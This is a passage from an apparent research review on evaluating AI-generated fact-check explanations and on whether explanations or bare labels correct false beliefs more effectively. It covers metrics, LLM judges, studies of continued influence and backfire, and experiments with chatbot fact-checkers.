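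Metrics that compare meanings also score a verdict against a single reference. Full Fact's vaccine verdict answered the blog's argument but did not cover how well the vaccines work. A system that explained their effectiveness instead could be right and still score poorly.

### Entailment and coherence

An entailment model takes two texts and estimates whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. CheckThat! 2026 used one to compare generated articles with professional ones, but such a model can also compare a verdict with its evidence. If the evidence were the council's list of 40 withdrawn routes, this check should reject the reversed bus verdict, which had the highest ROUGE score. It would accept "It is not true that the council has cut 400 bus routes", because the list implies that. The check catches unsupported statements but misses omissions, such as the actual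 number of routes cut.

Kotonya and Toni used entailment in 2020 to define three kinds of coherence for their health explanations. An explanation consists of sentences e₁ to e_N, C is the claim, ⊨ means "entails" and ¬ means "not":

- Strong global coherence: e_i ⊨ C for every sentence.
- Weak global coherence: no sentence has e_i ⊨ ¬C.
- Local coherence: no two sentences have e_i ⊨ ¬e_j.

The two global definitions work poorly for false claims, because a good explanation of a false claim should contradict it. Kotonya and Toni therefore counted a contradiction of a false claim as neutral. A refutation can then pass the weak test, which only rules out contradictions, but it still fails the strong test, which requires every sentence to imply the claim. A true claim's explanation also fails the strong test if it contains one sentence of background.

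They compared three entailment models with five people, who judged 25 explanations from each source. The table gives the percentage of explanations that passed.

| Explanations by | Judge | Strong global | Weak global | Local |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Journalists | People | 76.8 | 98.4 | 65.6 |
| Journalists | Entailment models | 1–9 | 76–88 | 52–55 |
| General version | People | 53.6 | 88.8 | 58.1 |
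| General version | Entailment models | 0–8 | 76–89 | 48–51 |
| Health-trained version | People | 60.4 | 76.8 | 59.3 |
| Health-trained version | Entailment models | 1–8 | 76–90 | 60–65 |

Kotonya and Toni conclude that entailment models reliably approximate human judgments of weak and local coherence, but not of strong coherence. Their evidence for weak and local coherence is thin. On weak coherence, people rated the health-trained system 12 points lower than the general one, while the models' scores for the two were almost the same. On local coherence, the health-trained system was 12 to 13 points ahead in the models' scores but only one point ahead in people's ratings. A developer relying on the models' scores could therefore choose a different system than one relying on people's ratings.

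People also found contradictions in about a third of the journalists' explanations. One reason may be that fact-checkers often state what is true in a claim and then what is false. An explanation of whether expired pancake mix is toxic, for example, covers both mouldy mix, which can be dangerous, and mix that is merely out of date, which usually isn't. None of the three measures checks whether an explanation is true, so an invented story that doesn't contradict itself can pass the local test.

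### Predicting the label

Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, also tested whether a model's explanation helps an observer predict the model's answer. In their example, a model picks answer B when the right answer is A. The human-written explanation supports A, so a word-matching score would be higher if the model's explanation supported A too, even though it would then contradict the model's own choice.

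The difficulty is that an explanation can simply give the answer away. A verdict that ends "We rate this claim False" makes the label easy to predict and may explain nothing. Hase and colleagues therefore separated explanations that leak the answer from those that don't. Let x be the input, ŷ the model's answer and ê its explanation. The term 1[ŷ | x, ê] is 1 if the observer predicts the answer from the input and explanation, and 0 if not. The explanation leaks (k = 1) if the observer can predict the answer from it alone. For each of the two groups, with n_k items:

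LAS_k = (1/n_k) Σ (1[ŷ | x, ê] − 1[ŷ | x])

LAS = ½ × (LAS₀ + LAS₁)

Suppose 80 of 100 verdicts leak the label. The observer correctly predicts 60 of those labels from the claim and evidence alone and all 80 with the verdict, a gain of 0.25. For the other 20, the observer gets 12 right without the verdict and 11 with it, a loss of 0.05. The unadjusted gain is 0.19, but the leakage-adjusted score, which weights the two groups equally, is 0.10.

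Hase and colleagues used the language model T5 as the observer on two tasks, answering common-sense questions and deciding whether one sentence follows from another. On the common-sense questions, human explanations scored 14.7 points and the best system 10.3. Another system scored −7.1, because its explanations misled the observer. BLEU, a word-matching score similar to ROUGE, did not correlate with these results. When the researchers acted as the observer themselves on 600 items, their scores correlated only moderately with T5's, at 0.29.

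The measure has two drawbacks for verdicts. Human explanations leaked the answer on about 85 per cent of the common-sense questions and 97 per cent of the sentence pairs. Most fact-checking verdicts leak it too, so half of the score would depend on the few that don't. The observer also predicts the label the system chose, not the correct one, so a clear defence of a wrong label scores well.

### Human ratings

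Annotators usually rank several verdicts or mark each one for qualities such as clarity and completeness. Hüsünbeyi and colleagues used an unusually detailed scheme for their 2026 evaluation of French and German explanations. Two German annotators and one French one scored texts by three models on 50 claims per language, without knowing which model wrote each text. They gave separate marks from 0 to 10 for correctness, coherence and completeness. The rules subtract two points from correctness for each fact that isn't in the evidence, up to four points. An explanation with many outside facts could therefore still get six out of ten for correctness if it had no other kinds of error.

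The German annotators' marks for coherence differed by only 0.46 points on average, yet Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement beyond chance, was −0.04. For correctness it was 0.42. The researchers attribute the low values to marks that varied very little, which leaves few real differences to agree about. Kotonya and Toni found that agreement also depends on the text. Agreement among their annotators, measured on a similar scale, was 0.24 to 0.48 for the journalists' explanations but only 0.06 to 0.17 for those of the general version.

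People may also rate explanations highly for the wrong reason. Hase and colleagues collected 902 ratings from crowd workers and found that the strongest predictor of a high rating was whether the explanation gave away the answer. Their own score, which adjusts for this leakage, did not correlate with the ratings. If readers of fact-checks rate explanations the same way, a blunt "This is false" will get a high rating more easily than a careful account of the evidence.

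Raters who see only the finished text can't tell whether it reflects how the system reached its label, and they may not notice that a decisive fact is missing. Helpfulness ratings on X have the same limits. Giving raters the evidence helps them spot omissions, but it makes each rating much slower, which is one reason researchers now use language models instead of human raters.

### Language models as judges

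Hüsünbeyi and colleagues also had GPT-4o score the explanations using G-Eval, a method in which the judge model reasons through a list of criteria and penalties before giving a score. All 18 average scores, covering three models, two languages and three criteria, were between 85.7 and 94.7 out of 100. The best and worst models were never more than 3.4 points apart.

The researchers report a strong correlation between GPT-4o and their annotators but give no coefficient. Their evidence is that GPT-4o and the annotators both ranked Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro first. With only three models to rank, two judges choosing at random would pick the same winner a third of the time. The result is better evidence for using GPT-4o to choose a model than for trusting its score on a single verdict.

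Studies of other kinds of explanation have measured how well language-model judges agree with people. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) tested three such judges on legal reasoning about cases from the European Court of Human Rights. The judges agreed with one another on comprehensiveness far more than the human annotators did (0.41 against 0.09), but each judge's scores correlated only weakly with the average human score (0.16 to 0.33). Agreement between judges is therefore poor evidence that they are right. However, the human average was so noisy that no judge could have matched it closely. In *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026), language models reached at best fair agreement with a legal expert, on a sample of only 30 documents.

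Judges can also be far too lenient. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) tested whether judges could tell which explanations of a denied request gave advice that would work. When asked whether the reasons were correct, the judges gave 84 to 89 per cent of the explanations a 4 or 5 out of 5. The chance that a judge rated a good explanation above a bad one was between 0.56 and 0.62, where guessing would give 0.5. GPT-4 Turbo was similarly lenient in the debate experiment by Kim and colleagues.

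The wording of the question made a large difference. When the researchers asked about the outcome instead of the reasons, one judge, Luna, separated good explanations from bad ones with a score of 0.97. Luna's rating of overall quality scored 0.94 when it came straight after the outcome question and 0.89 when the researchers asked for it alone. The judges showed no sign of favouring their own work, since leaving out each judge's own explanations changed no score by more than 0.005.

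Judges do much better with an official answer to compare against. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a judge agreed with people on 88 per cent of answers to legal questions. In most of the disagreements, the judge rejected an answer that people accepted, for example because it was correct but vague. Verdicts rarely have an official answer. A professional's verdict can be used instead, but the judge may then mark down a sound verdict for using a different argument, much as ROUGE does.

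### Can readers tell right from wrong?

*Justified or Just Convincing?* proposed in 2026 to score a justification by whether it helps a reader tell a right answer from a wrong one. The researchers call this error verifiability. A reader first judges an answer without the justification, and a reader then judges it with the justification. This produces four groups of answers:

- wrong answers that the reader accepted at first (FP);
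- wrong answers that the reader rejected at first (TN);
- right answers that the reader rejected at first (FN);
- right answers that the reader accepted at first (TP).

For each group, v is the share of answers that the reader judges correctly with the justification. The score is the plain average:

v_bal = ¼ × (v_FP + v_TN + v_FN + v_TP)

If a model is right 90 per cent of the time, a reader who accepts all its verdicts is also right 90 per cent of the time. That reader's v_bal is only 0.5, because the four shares are 0, 0, 1 and 1. A justification that adds nothing, such as "It is not true that" followed by the claim, would also score 0.5, because it leaves the reader's opinion unchanged and the shares are 0, 1, 0 and 1.

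In a small human study, 19 undergraduates judged whether answers to 40 mathematics problems were correct. They were right 83.6 per cent of the time without justifications for the answers and 80.9 per cent with them. Judgments from three language models matched the students' moderately well, so the researchers used those models in place of human readers in larger tests.

In those tests, further training of one small model, Tulu 3.1, raised its accuracy on school mathematics by 56 percentage points but hardly changed its v_bal. After a stage of training on people's preferences between answers, the readers' success with wrong answers they had first accepted fell from 0.72 to 0.60. The researchers suggest that this training made wrong answers read more smoothly, which removed clues to their errors. Across seven models, the most accurate tended to have the lowest v_bal.

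Rewriting the justifications to be simpler, more formal or more structured changed v_bal by between −0.08 and +0.04, with no consistent pattern. Making them sound less certain helped very little. Two other fixes worked consistently, each for one kind of question:

1. For mathematics, a model compares the answer with several other attempts at the same problem and rewrites the justification to point out where they disagree. This raised v_bal by 0.02 to 0.08.
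2. For factual questions, a stronger model checks each statement in the justification, and the rewritten version marks the doubtful ones. This raised v_bal by 0.03 to 0.09.

Both fixes add information that the original justification didn't contain. The second also needs a reliable fact-checker, and a newsroom that had one could use it to correct the verdict itself. The researchers did not test fact-checking verdicts, and all the factual results come from machine readers. The score also records only a judgement about one answer, not whether a reader's beliefs change.

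### What fact-checkers ask for

In the summer of 2024, Warren and colleagues asked ten fact-checkers and investigative journalists from five continents what an automated system should explain. Nine raised replicability, nine raised verifiability, and eight raised the explanation of uncertainty.

Verifiability means that a fact-checker can follow the system's evidence to its source. The interviewees wanted links and the exact passage, or the moment in a video, that supported the verdict. They preferred primary sources such as court documents and official datasets to news reports. Replicability also requires that a reader can see which databases the system searched, which search terms it used, and why it chose one source over another. One Polish fact-checker described giving readers directions down to the page number.

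Several interviewees found percentages useless for expressing uncertainty. "What does 65 versus 74 confidence mean?" one asked. Another wanted to know the reason for the doubt, for example that a report came from a scientist whose papers had often been retracted. When the evidence is incomplete, an explanation should name the missing information so that a fact-checker can ask an expert for it.

The interviewees' own explanations also vary with the verdict. For a false claim, they explain where the error came from, such as a misquotation or cherry-picked data. For a misleading one, they supply the missing context, which usually takes longer.

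Eldifrawi and colleagues name ten desirable properties for written verdicts, including completeness, brevity and impartiality. Warren and colleagues object that such lists reflect what developers expect users to want. Their interviews supported some of the properties, including coherence and impartiality, but they warn against shortening a verdict by cutting details that a fact-checker needs to repeat the work.

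Word-matching scores can penalise those details. If the system adds a source to the human verdict on the bus claim and writes "The council has cut 40 bus routes, not 400, according to its published timetables", the verdict's ROUGE-1 score is 0.78. The reversed verdict, with no source, still scores 1.00.

The interviewees disagreed about how much it matters that an explanation is faithful to the model, meaning that it reflects how the system reached its verdict. Only three raised this as a concern. Some wanted an explanation they could pass on to readers, even if the system worked differently inside. An American journalist worried that a system might invent the method it claimed to have used, and said she would need to be "pretty confident in the tool" before relying on its explanation.

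## Do explanations correct beliefs better than labels?

Professional fact-checkers want explanations so that they can check a system's work. Researchers who build the systems often have ordinary readers in mind, and argue that the word "false" alone often won't convince them. A stronger version of the argument is that a bare label can backfire and leave people more convinced of the false claim. If either version is right, explanations should correct more beliefs than labels do.

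### The warehouse fire

Both versions draw on research that Lewandowsky, Ecker and colleagues (2012) reviewed in *Misinformation and Its Correction*. In the standard experiment, people read a series of reports about a warehouse fire. Early reports blame gas cylinders and oil paints carelessly stored in a closet. Some participants later read that the closet was empty. The researchers then ask questions such as what caused the black smoke, and count the answers that mention the gas or the paint.

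A retraction at most halves the number of these answers, even among people who remember reading it. Psychologists call this the continued influence effect, and it differs from backfire. Let B₀ be the average belief among people who never met the claim, B₁ the average among people who met it without a correction, and B₂ the average among people who met both:

- Continued influence: B₂ > B₀
- Backfire: B₂ > B₁

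If belief in a claim is 10 per cent without exposure to it, 60 per cent after exposure and 35 per cent after a correction, the correction has removed half of the claim's effect. The claim still has some influence, but the correction has not backfired.

One explanation for continued influence is that people build a causal account of an event. In the warehouse story, negligence put the paint in the closet, and the paint together with an electrical fault caused the fire. Removing the paint leaves the fire unexplained, and people seem to prefer a wrong account to one with a gap. In several experiments, the effect disappeared when participants were given another cause, for example when they read that there had been no paint or gas but that investigators had found arson materials.

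People relied on the false account even more when the correction strengthened its denial by adding that paint and gas "were never on the premises". Explaining how the mistake arose (a truckers' strike had prevented the delivery) helped somewhat.

According to Lewandowsky and colleagues, a good replacement for a false claim is plausible, accounts for the same facts and ideally explains why people believed the claim. Their example is a suspected weapons site in Iraq. Saying it was a grain silo leaves the original suspicion unexplained, but saying it was a chemical factory helps explain it, because the factory might contain some of the same materials as a weapons plant.

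Full Fact's vaccine verdict only partly meets this standard. It states that the blog misused the official case rates but doesn't explain why those rates were higher among vaccinated people.

### What the review did not claim

The warehouse experiments tested full-sentence corrections, not labels. One of these, "The closet was actually empty," denies a fact without replacing it. The results suggest that a verdict should offer another account of events, but they don't show that the word "false" does harm.

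The review's warnings about backfire apply to explanations at least as much as to labels. Repeating a false claim to refute it may make it more familiar, and familiar statements seem truer. In one study, people read a health leaflet that set myths about flu vaccination beside facts. They could tell the two apart immediately, but half an hour later they mistook more myths for facts than people who had never seen the leaflet. A verdict that restates the claim at length could have the same effect.

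A rebuttal with too many arguments could backfire, because people may prefer a simple myth to a complicated refutation. Lewandowsky and colleagues called this the overkill effect and advised writers to keep rebuttals short. They also described mock trials in which a judge told jurors to disregard some evidence. Jurors convicted more often when the judge added a long legal explanation than when the judge gave no explanation, perhaps because people resist being told what to think.

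The review recommended a brief rebuttal with an alternative explanation. This gives some support to two-sentence verdicts, but less to long ones that list every piece of evidence.

### Backfire is rare

The best-known evidence of backfire was a 2010 study by the political scientists Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler. In it, conservatives who read a correction stating that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction became more likely to believe that it had them.

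Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter then tested many more topics. Their early results covered 8,100 people and 36 topics, and corrections backfired on only one, the Iraqi weapons (Poynter, 2016). The later version had more than 10,000 participants and 52 topics. According to Mind Hacks' *The backfire effect is elusive* (2018), corrections moved beliefs significantly towards the facts on 85 per cent of issues among liberals, 96 per cent among moderates and 83 per cent among conservatives.

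Guess and Coppock (2018), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, looked for the effect where theory made it most likely. In one of three experiments, about 2,100 Americans took part in a survey on gun control shortly after the mass shooting in Orlando in 2016. Some saw graphs suggesting that gun control saves lives, some saw graphs suggesting the opposite and some saw neither. If Y_i is person i's support for gun control, the effect of the favourable graphs on that person is:

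τ_i = Y_i(favourable graphs) − Y_i(no graphs)

Backlash means τ_i is negative. Nobody can observe both values for the same person, so the researchers compared group averages and separately examined people who had opposed gun control beforehand. They found no backlash in any of the three experiments.

The average belief can move towards the evidence even when some people move away from it. If 90 people move one point towards the evidence and 10 move one point away, the average change is +0.8. Guess and Coppock therefore call backlash "the exception, not the rule", but don't claim that it never happens. A later note, *Errata*, corrects eight errors in the article, none of which changes a conclusion. Guess and Coppock also cite a finding, since replicated, that correcting a myth about vaccines made people who were already wary of vaccination less willing to get vaccinated. A correction can presumably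 make a belief more accurate and still change behaviour for the worse.

These experiments gave people facts and evidence rather than one-word ratings, so they mainly count against the idea that explanations backfire. The evidence on labels comes from other studies.

### Labels work on their own

Martel and Rand, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, combined 21 experiments involving 14,133 adults. Some participants saw headlines without labels, and others saw the same headlines with fact-checkers' warnings on the false ones. Reynolds (2024) reports in *Fact checks work* that the labels reduced belief in false headlines by nearly 30 per cent and the intention to share them by nearly 25 per cent. Belief still fell by around 20 per cent among the quarter of participants who trusted fact-checkers least, and by 12.9 per cent among those with no trust in them.

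Horne (2024), in *Does the Source of a Warning Matter?*, tested labels on 2,049 people. The labels came from the platform, other users, an AI system or fact-checkers, and all four kinds lowered trust in false information.

These results undermine the claim that a bare label backfires, but they don't show that a label removes the whole effect of a false claim. Participants in such experiments usually rate a headline's accuracy, which is easier than answering a new question without drawing on the false information. A person may correctly rate the paint story as false and still mention paint when asked about the smoke. Researchers have largely given up on backfire as a general rule, but they still accept this continued influence. Ecker, Prike and colleagues, in *Don't believe them! Reducing misinformation influence through source discreditation*, describe it as common after corrections.

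The useful comparison is therefore between a label and a label with reasons, in the same experiment.

### One stop sign, two messages

*Is Explanation the Cure?* (Hsu, Dai and colleagues, 2023) compared labels with explanations using 24 claims from PolitiFact, half of them false and half true, balanced between the two American parties. Each participant rated four false and four true claims and then saw them again. One group saw a warning tag on the false claims, one saw an explanation written by GPT-4, and a control group saw the claims unchanged. Everyone rated the claims again immediately and at least 24 hours later. The table gives the percentage of correct ratings.

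| Group | False claims: before | Straight after | A day or more later | True claims: before | Straight after | A day or more later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation | 41 | 77 | 69 | 35 | 44 | 40 |
| Warning tag | 40 | 72 | 66 | 33 | 52 | 49 |
| Control | 40 | 38 | 38 | 35 | 37 | 34 |

Both interventions worked, and most of the benefit lasted. The explanation group kept 28 of the 36 points it had gained on false claims, and the tag group kept 26 of 32. Explanations and tags did not differ significantly at either time (p = 0.65 immediately afterwards and 0.99 later).

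The study was too small to show that the two are equal. Each group had about 72 of the 215 participants, who gave roughly 288 ratings of false claims. Even if all the ratings were independent, the margin of error on the five-point gap would be about seven points either way. The data fit anything from a slight disadvantage for explanations to an advantage of about 12 points. Ratings by the same person tend to be similar, so the real margin is wider.

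On true claims, which never came with a message, the tag group improved by 19 points and the explanation group by 9. Across all eight claims, the tag group was right slightly more often than the explanation group, both straight afterwards (62 per cent against 60.5) and later (57.5 against 54.5). One possible reason is that people took the absence of a tag as a sign that a claim was true. That inference was correct in this experiment because every false claim had a tag, but on a real platform most false posts have none.

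The design also gave explanations little chance to stand out. The tag consisted of a stop sign with a warning, and the researchers changed only the text for the explanation group. Hsu and colleagues suggest that people may have reacted to the red sign without reading further. The experiment tested whether one sentence adds anything to a stop sign, and the result might differ for a sentence on its own or for a sign with a full verdict beneath it.

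The sentences also explained unusually little. GPT-4 was told that the claim was false and asked to write one sentence in the form "If we were to say … instead of … the claim would be correct." For the invented claim that a council has cut 400 bus routes, it would write "If we were to say 40 instead of 400, the claim would be correct." This gives the right number but no source and no reason for the error. It corrects a detail, whereas the arson materials in the warehouse experiment supplied a different cause for the fire.

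The researchers removed participants in the two intervention groups who said they hadn't noticed any debunking, so the effects in the table are probably larger than either intervention would achieve in a busy feed. They also checked every explanation for errors, so the result applies only to correct explanations.

### Which kinds of explanation help

The sentence form came from work by Dai and colleagues (2022), some of whom also worked on this study. They generated counterfactual explanations, which identify the smallest change that would alter the label, and compared them with summaries of the evidence. Hsu and colleagues report that people did better with the counterfactual explanations. They reason that a summary represents what the documents say, which may not include why the claim is wrong. The sentences that Russo and colleagues' method selected for the claim about vaccine deaths had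 this weakness.

Counterfactuals suit claims with one wrong detail, but not the "Peppa Pig" claim, because the study behind it doesn't exist and no small change would make the claim true.

Other research gives some support to adding detail. *Do explanations increase the effectiveness of AI-crowd generated fake news warnings?* (Epstein, Foppiani and colleagues, 2021) cites two relevant studies. In a 2017 meta-analysis, Chan and colleagues found that detailed debunking messages worked better than less detailed ones. In an experiment by Martel, Mosleh and Rand, the style of a correction, including whether its explanation was simple or deep, made very little difference. The experiment deserves at least as much weight, because an experiment can vary style alone, while a meta-analysis compares studies that may differ in many other ways. A more recent literature review, *On the Effectiveness of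 Fact Checking Information* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026), concludes that design plays a small part in how well a fact-check works, and that explanations are the most notable way to improve it.

In an online experiment reported in *Reducing Misinformation Credibility*, Mena (2025) found signs that explanations make warning labels more effective against false messages that seem highly credible. This is plausible because readers who find a message convincing have a reason to believe it that a label doesn't address, while readers who already doubt it need little persuading. If the benefit depends on how believable a claim is, that could also explain why experiments that mix believable and unbelievable claims find little difference on average.

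### Explaining the label instead of the claim

An explanation can also describe how a system produced its label. It might state that ordinary users rated a headline and an algorithm combined their ratings, without giving any facts about the headline. Such a text isn't a verdict in the sense used here, but studies of these texts are often cited as evidence that "explanations" help.

Epstein and colleagues tested labels with and without an explanation on 1,473 Americans. Participants saw ten true and ten false headlines and rated from 1 to 6 how likely they would be to share each one. One group saw labels on the false headlines from a supposed system that combined human raters with AI. A second group saw the same labels with a description of how the system worked, which was identical on every headline. A third group saw no labels.

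Epstein and colleagues measured sharing discernment, the gap between people's willingness to share true and false headlines. The gap was 0.267 points in the group without labels. The label added 0.135, and the label with its description added 0.217. The researchers write that the description roughly doubled the label's effect, but the increase was about 60 per cent. The difference between the two labelled groups could also be due to chance (p = 0.110).

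The difference may be small partly because both labelled groups had read a description of the system before they began, so the label group had some explanation too. The description did not increase trust in the labels. Many participants also misremembered what they had seen. Some in the labelled groups reported seeing no labels, and people who had seen only the plain label were more likely to say that it had included an explanation than that it had not.

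A description of the system takes almost no work to provide, because the same text can be used for every headline. But it can't give readers a true account to replace a false one. The study neither supports nor weakens the case for written verdicts about individual claims.

### Comments, links and the truth sandwich

On social media, an ordinary user's reply often takes the place of a label or a professional verdict. Altay, Andı and colleagues (2025), in *The small effects of short user corrections on misinformation*, tested such replies on 1,000 people each in Britain, Brazil and India. Participants rated nine real Facebook posts about Covid-19, six of them false. Two of the three experimental groups saw a short comment under four of the false posts saying that the post was wrong. For one of these groups, the comment also linked to a news organisation's fact-check, with a preview showing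 its headline and source.

The table gives the change in how accurate people thought the false posts were, on a scale from 0 to 3, compared with people who saw no comments.

| Country | Comment only | Comment with link |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | −0.01 | −0.07 |
| Brazil | −0.08 | −0.10 |
| India | −0.08 | −0.16 |

Only the Indian result with the link was statistically significant. Across the three countries, the link lowered belief by a further 0.05, which could be due to chance (p = 0.10). Corrections had less room to lower belief among British participants. Judging by the reported percentages, they rated the uncorrected false posts at about 0.85 on average, compared with roughly 1.5 in Brazil and India.

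None of the corrections backfired, but short comments seem to correct beliefs much less than fact-checkers' labels do. The studies differ too much for a direct comparison, since Martel and Rand's participants saw official warnings on headlines and Altay and colleagues' participants saw remarks by strangers. Participants couldn't click on the link, so it added only the headline of a fact-check, and the study didn't test a full verdict in the reply. The corrections did not affect belief in the uncorrected posts, whether true or false. Epstein and colleagues, by contrast, describe an earlier experiment in which labels on some false headlines made the unlabelled headlines seem more accurate.

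Fear of repeating a myth led to another format, the "truth sandwich", which puts the false claim between two layers of accurate information. *Beyond Belief Correction* (Tulin, Hameleers and colleagues, 2025) tested it on 752 Dutch people. The claim was that the order in which people eat the parts of a meal affects their weight, however many calories they eat. Professional fact-checkers helped to write the texts. Four of them used the classic format, which repeats the claim in the heading and then refutes it. These four varied in their verdict, false or mostly false, and in whether they had an explicit label. A control group read no fact-check and rated the claim's credibility at 2.86 out of 5.

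| Fact-check | Change in the claim's credibility | Change in share choosing to read another fact-check |
|---|---|---|
| Classic, "false", with label | −0.26 | −5 points |
| Classic, "false", no label | −0.05 | −12 points |
| Classic, "mostly false", with label | −0.11 | −1 point |
| Classic, "mostly false", no label | −0.39 | −13 points |
| Truth sandwich | +0.16 | −4 points |

Every format except the truth sandwich lowered the claim's credibility. Credibility rose slightly after the truth sandwich, but that could be chance. The classic formats lowered credibility even though they repeated the myth in the most prominent place. This is evidence against the warning that repeating a myth makes it more familiar and therefore more believable, though only for one claim and only immediately after reading.

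Tulin and colleagues found no overall effect of labels, but they counted the truth sandwich as a text without a label. Among the four classic texts alone, belief fell by an average of about 0.19 with a label and 0.22 without, which is still no real difference. Every participant outside the control group read a full fact-check, so the study tested what a label adds to an explanation. Hsu and colleagues had tested what an explanation adds to a tag. In both studies, the addition made little difference to belief, perhaps because readers can learn from either message alone that the claim is wrong.

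### What explanations add besides belief

Labels and explanations may still affect readers' views of the fact-checker differently. Participants in the Dutch study rated the intentions of the truth sandwich's writers about 0.3 points higher on a seven-point scale than those of the writers of three of the four classic texts, but their trust in fact-checkers did not vary with the format. The two classic texts without labels made people less willing to read another fact-check, especially one on an unrelated topic, asylum seekers. Readers may not want another fact-check after working through one without a clear conclusion, in which case a label helps to keep them.

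Mena found that explanations made people see warning labels as more informative and helped them remember which fact-checking organisation was the source. Remembering the source could help people who see the claim again and want to know who checked it, and it could help a newsroom build a reputation. Ratings of a single claim's accuracy don't measure either benefit.

Explanations also give people something to examine. He, Horne and Nevo describe earlier research in which readers treated a label as a quick cue and looked no further, and they suggest that a chatbot's explanations and sources make it easier to weigh the evidence. Readers who see only a label have to trust whoever issued it, which is riskier when the issuer is an AI system. When Hsu and colleagues asked participants why they had given each rating, those who had seen a tag or an explanation a day or more earlier were about as likely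 as the control group, or slightly more likely, to have searched online. So neither tags nor explanations clearly discouraged readers from checking for themselves, and explanations had no evident advantage over tags in this respect.

The case for explanations is strongest when claims are partly true. Chuai, Lenzini and Sergeeva (2025) point out that warning labels don't account for "fuzzy" misinformation, which isn't entirely fake. In the Dutch experiment, the most effective text judged the claim mostly false, explained when it was true and when it wasn't, and had no label. Adding a label made that text less effective but made the "false" text more effective. With about 125 people in each group, both differences could be due to chance, but the pattern makes sense because "false" sums up a refutation well, while "mostly false" leaves readers to guess which part is true.

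Most experiments can't detect this advantage because they count any fall in belief as a success. If a politician says correctly that productivity has improved but wrongly that unemployment has fallen, a warning label that makes people doubt both statements would score well, even though it misleads them about productivity. A fair test would ask about each statement separately, and a good verdict should lower belief only in the false one.

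## How readers respond to AI-written verdicts, including wrong ones

Hsu and colleagues checked every explanation for errors before showing it to anyone. But a system that writes verdicts for the public will sometimes be wrong, and its readers usually can't tell when. Its effect therefore depends on how people react to both right and wrong verdicts, and on how common the wrong ones are.

### Belief and discernment

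An experiment that uses only false claims measures belief. Truth discernment also takes true claims into account:

D = (share of true items believed) − (share of false items believed)

Wack and Warren cite experiments in which fact-checks and media literacy advice lowered the credibility of both factual and false information. Suppose a reader believes 60 per cent of true headlines and 40 per cent of false ones, and fact-checks make the reader more suspicious of everything, so the shares fall to 50 and 30 per cent. Belief in false headlines has dropped by a quarter, but discernment, the gap between the two shares, is still 20 points.

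Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues on Democracy*, measured only belief. They recruited 1,802 Republicans who believed that fraud had affected the 2020 presidential election. Conversations in which an AI system fact-checked each person's own claim lowered confidence in that claim more than a plain statement that it was wrong did. All the claims were false, so the result doesn't show whether the conversations also made people doubt accurate reports about elections.

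### A system that was good only at false headlines

DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, showed 2,159 Americans the same 40 political headlines, half true and half false. Some participants judged whether each headline was accurate, and others decided whether they would share it. In both groups, participants saw either no fact-checks, professional fact-checks, a ChatGPT 3.5 verdict under every headline, or a button they could click to see ChatGPT's verdict. The table gives ChatGPT's verdicts on the 40 headlines.

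| Headlines | Called true | Unsure | Called false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 true | 3 | 13 | 4 |
| 20 false | 0 | 2 | 18 |

Professional fact-checks raised belief discernment by 18 points. ChatGPT's verdicts lowered it by 4.5 points among participants who had to see them, though this could be chance (95 per cent confidence interval −10 to +1), and hardly changed it among those who could choose whether to see them. Professional fact-checks also raised sharing discernment by 9 points, while ChatGPT's verdicts did not raise it.

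ChatGPT correctly identified 90 per cent of the false headlines, but this could do little to help readers, because even professional fact-checks barely changed belief in false headlines. Most of the benefit of professional fact-checks came from raising belief in true headlines by nearly 16 points, and ChatGPT confirmed only three true headlines. The larger benefit for true headlines fits a meta-analysis of 67 articles, cited by Wack and Warren, in which people were worse at recognising true news than false news.

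ChatGPT's verdicts lowered belief by 13 points for the four true headlines it labeled false, and raised belief by 9 points for the two false headlines it gave an uncertain verdict on. These six headlines account for about 3.5 points of the 4.5-point fall in discernment.

Participants who could click a button to see ChatGPT's verdicts opened about half of them. When ChatGPT correctly called a false headline false, participants who opened the verdict were 29 points more likely to believe the headline than those who didn't. Reading the verdict probably didn't cause this difference, since participants chose which verdicts to open and may have been more curious about headlines they already found believable.

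The experiment can't separate the effects of accuracy and authorship. Participants who read ChatGPT's verdicts knew it had written them, but the researchers didn't tell those who read the professional ones who had written them. The experiment also used ChatGPT 3.5, an old model, without web search.

### Chatbots that search and cite

He, Horne and Nevo used GPT-5.1, a much newer model, with live web search. They built one chatbot that searched left-leaning news sites and another that searched right-leaning ones, and told each to reflect the matching political outlook. Both had to begin their answers with "True", "False" or "Unverifiable", cite at least three sources and, if possible, include a fact-checking site such as Snopes.

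The 705 American participants each rated their trust in eight political headlines from 1 to 5. They then asked a chatbot about each headline at least once and rated the headline again. In the first study, participants used each of the two chatbots for four headlines. In the second, they chose one chatbot for all eight. The chatbots correctly labelled 85 to 91 per cent of false headlines and 80 to 91 per cent of true ones, depending on the chatbot and the study. The table gives the average change in trust.

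| Chatbot's verdict | True headlines, study 1 | True headlines, study 2 | False headlines, study 1 | False headlines, study 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | +0.93 | +1.09 | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| Incorrect | −0.96 | −1.02 | +0.45 | +0.27 |
| "Unverifiable" | −0.63 | +0.19 | −0.49 | −0.66 |

Correct verdicts raised trust in true headlines and lowered trust in false ones. However, no group rated the headlines twice without a chatbot, so some of the change may come from participants guessing what the researchers expected when they saw the same question again right after a verdict.

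Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026), in *@Grok Is This True?*, collected 1,671,841 English-language fact-check requests that X users sent to Grok and Perplexity between February and September 2025. In a survey experiment with 1,592 Americans, the chatbots' fact-checks made beliefs more accurate, by about as much as professional fact-checks had in other studies. DeVerna and colleagues had compared professional and AI fact-checks within one experiment, which is a fairer test than comparing results across studies.

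### How often the chatbots are right

Renault and colleagues also compared the chatbots with professional fact-checkers on 100 posts. Grok agreed with the professionals 54.5 per cent of the time and Perplexity 57.7 per cent, while the professionals agreed with one another 64 per cent of the time. According to Wack and Warren, a later version of the study covers 188 posts, on which Grok-3 agreed with the professionals 57.9 per cent of the time and the professionals agreed with one another 59.3 per cent. Disagreement between Grok and one fact-checker is therefore weak evidence that Grok is wrong, since a second fact-checker would often have disagreed with the first too.

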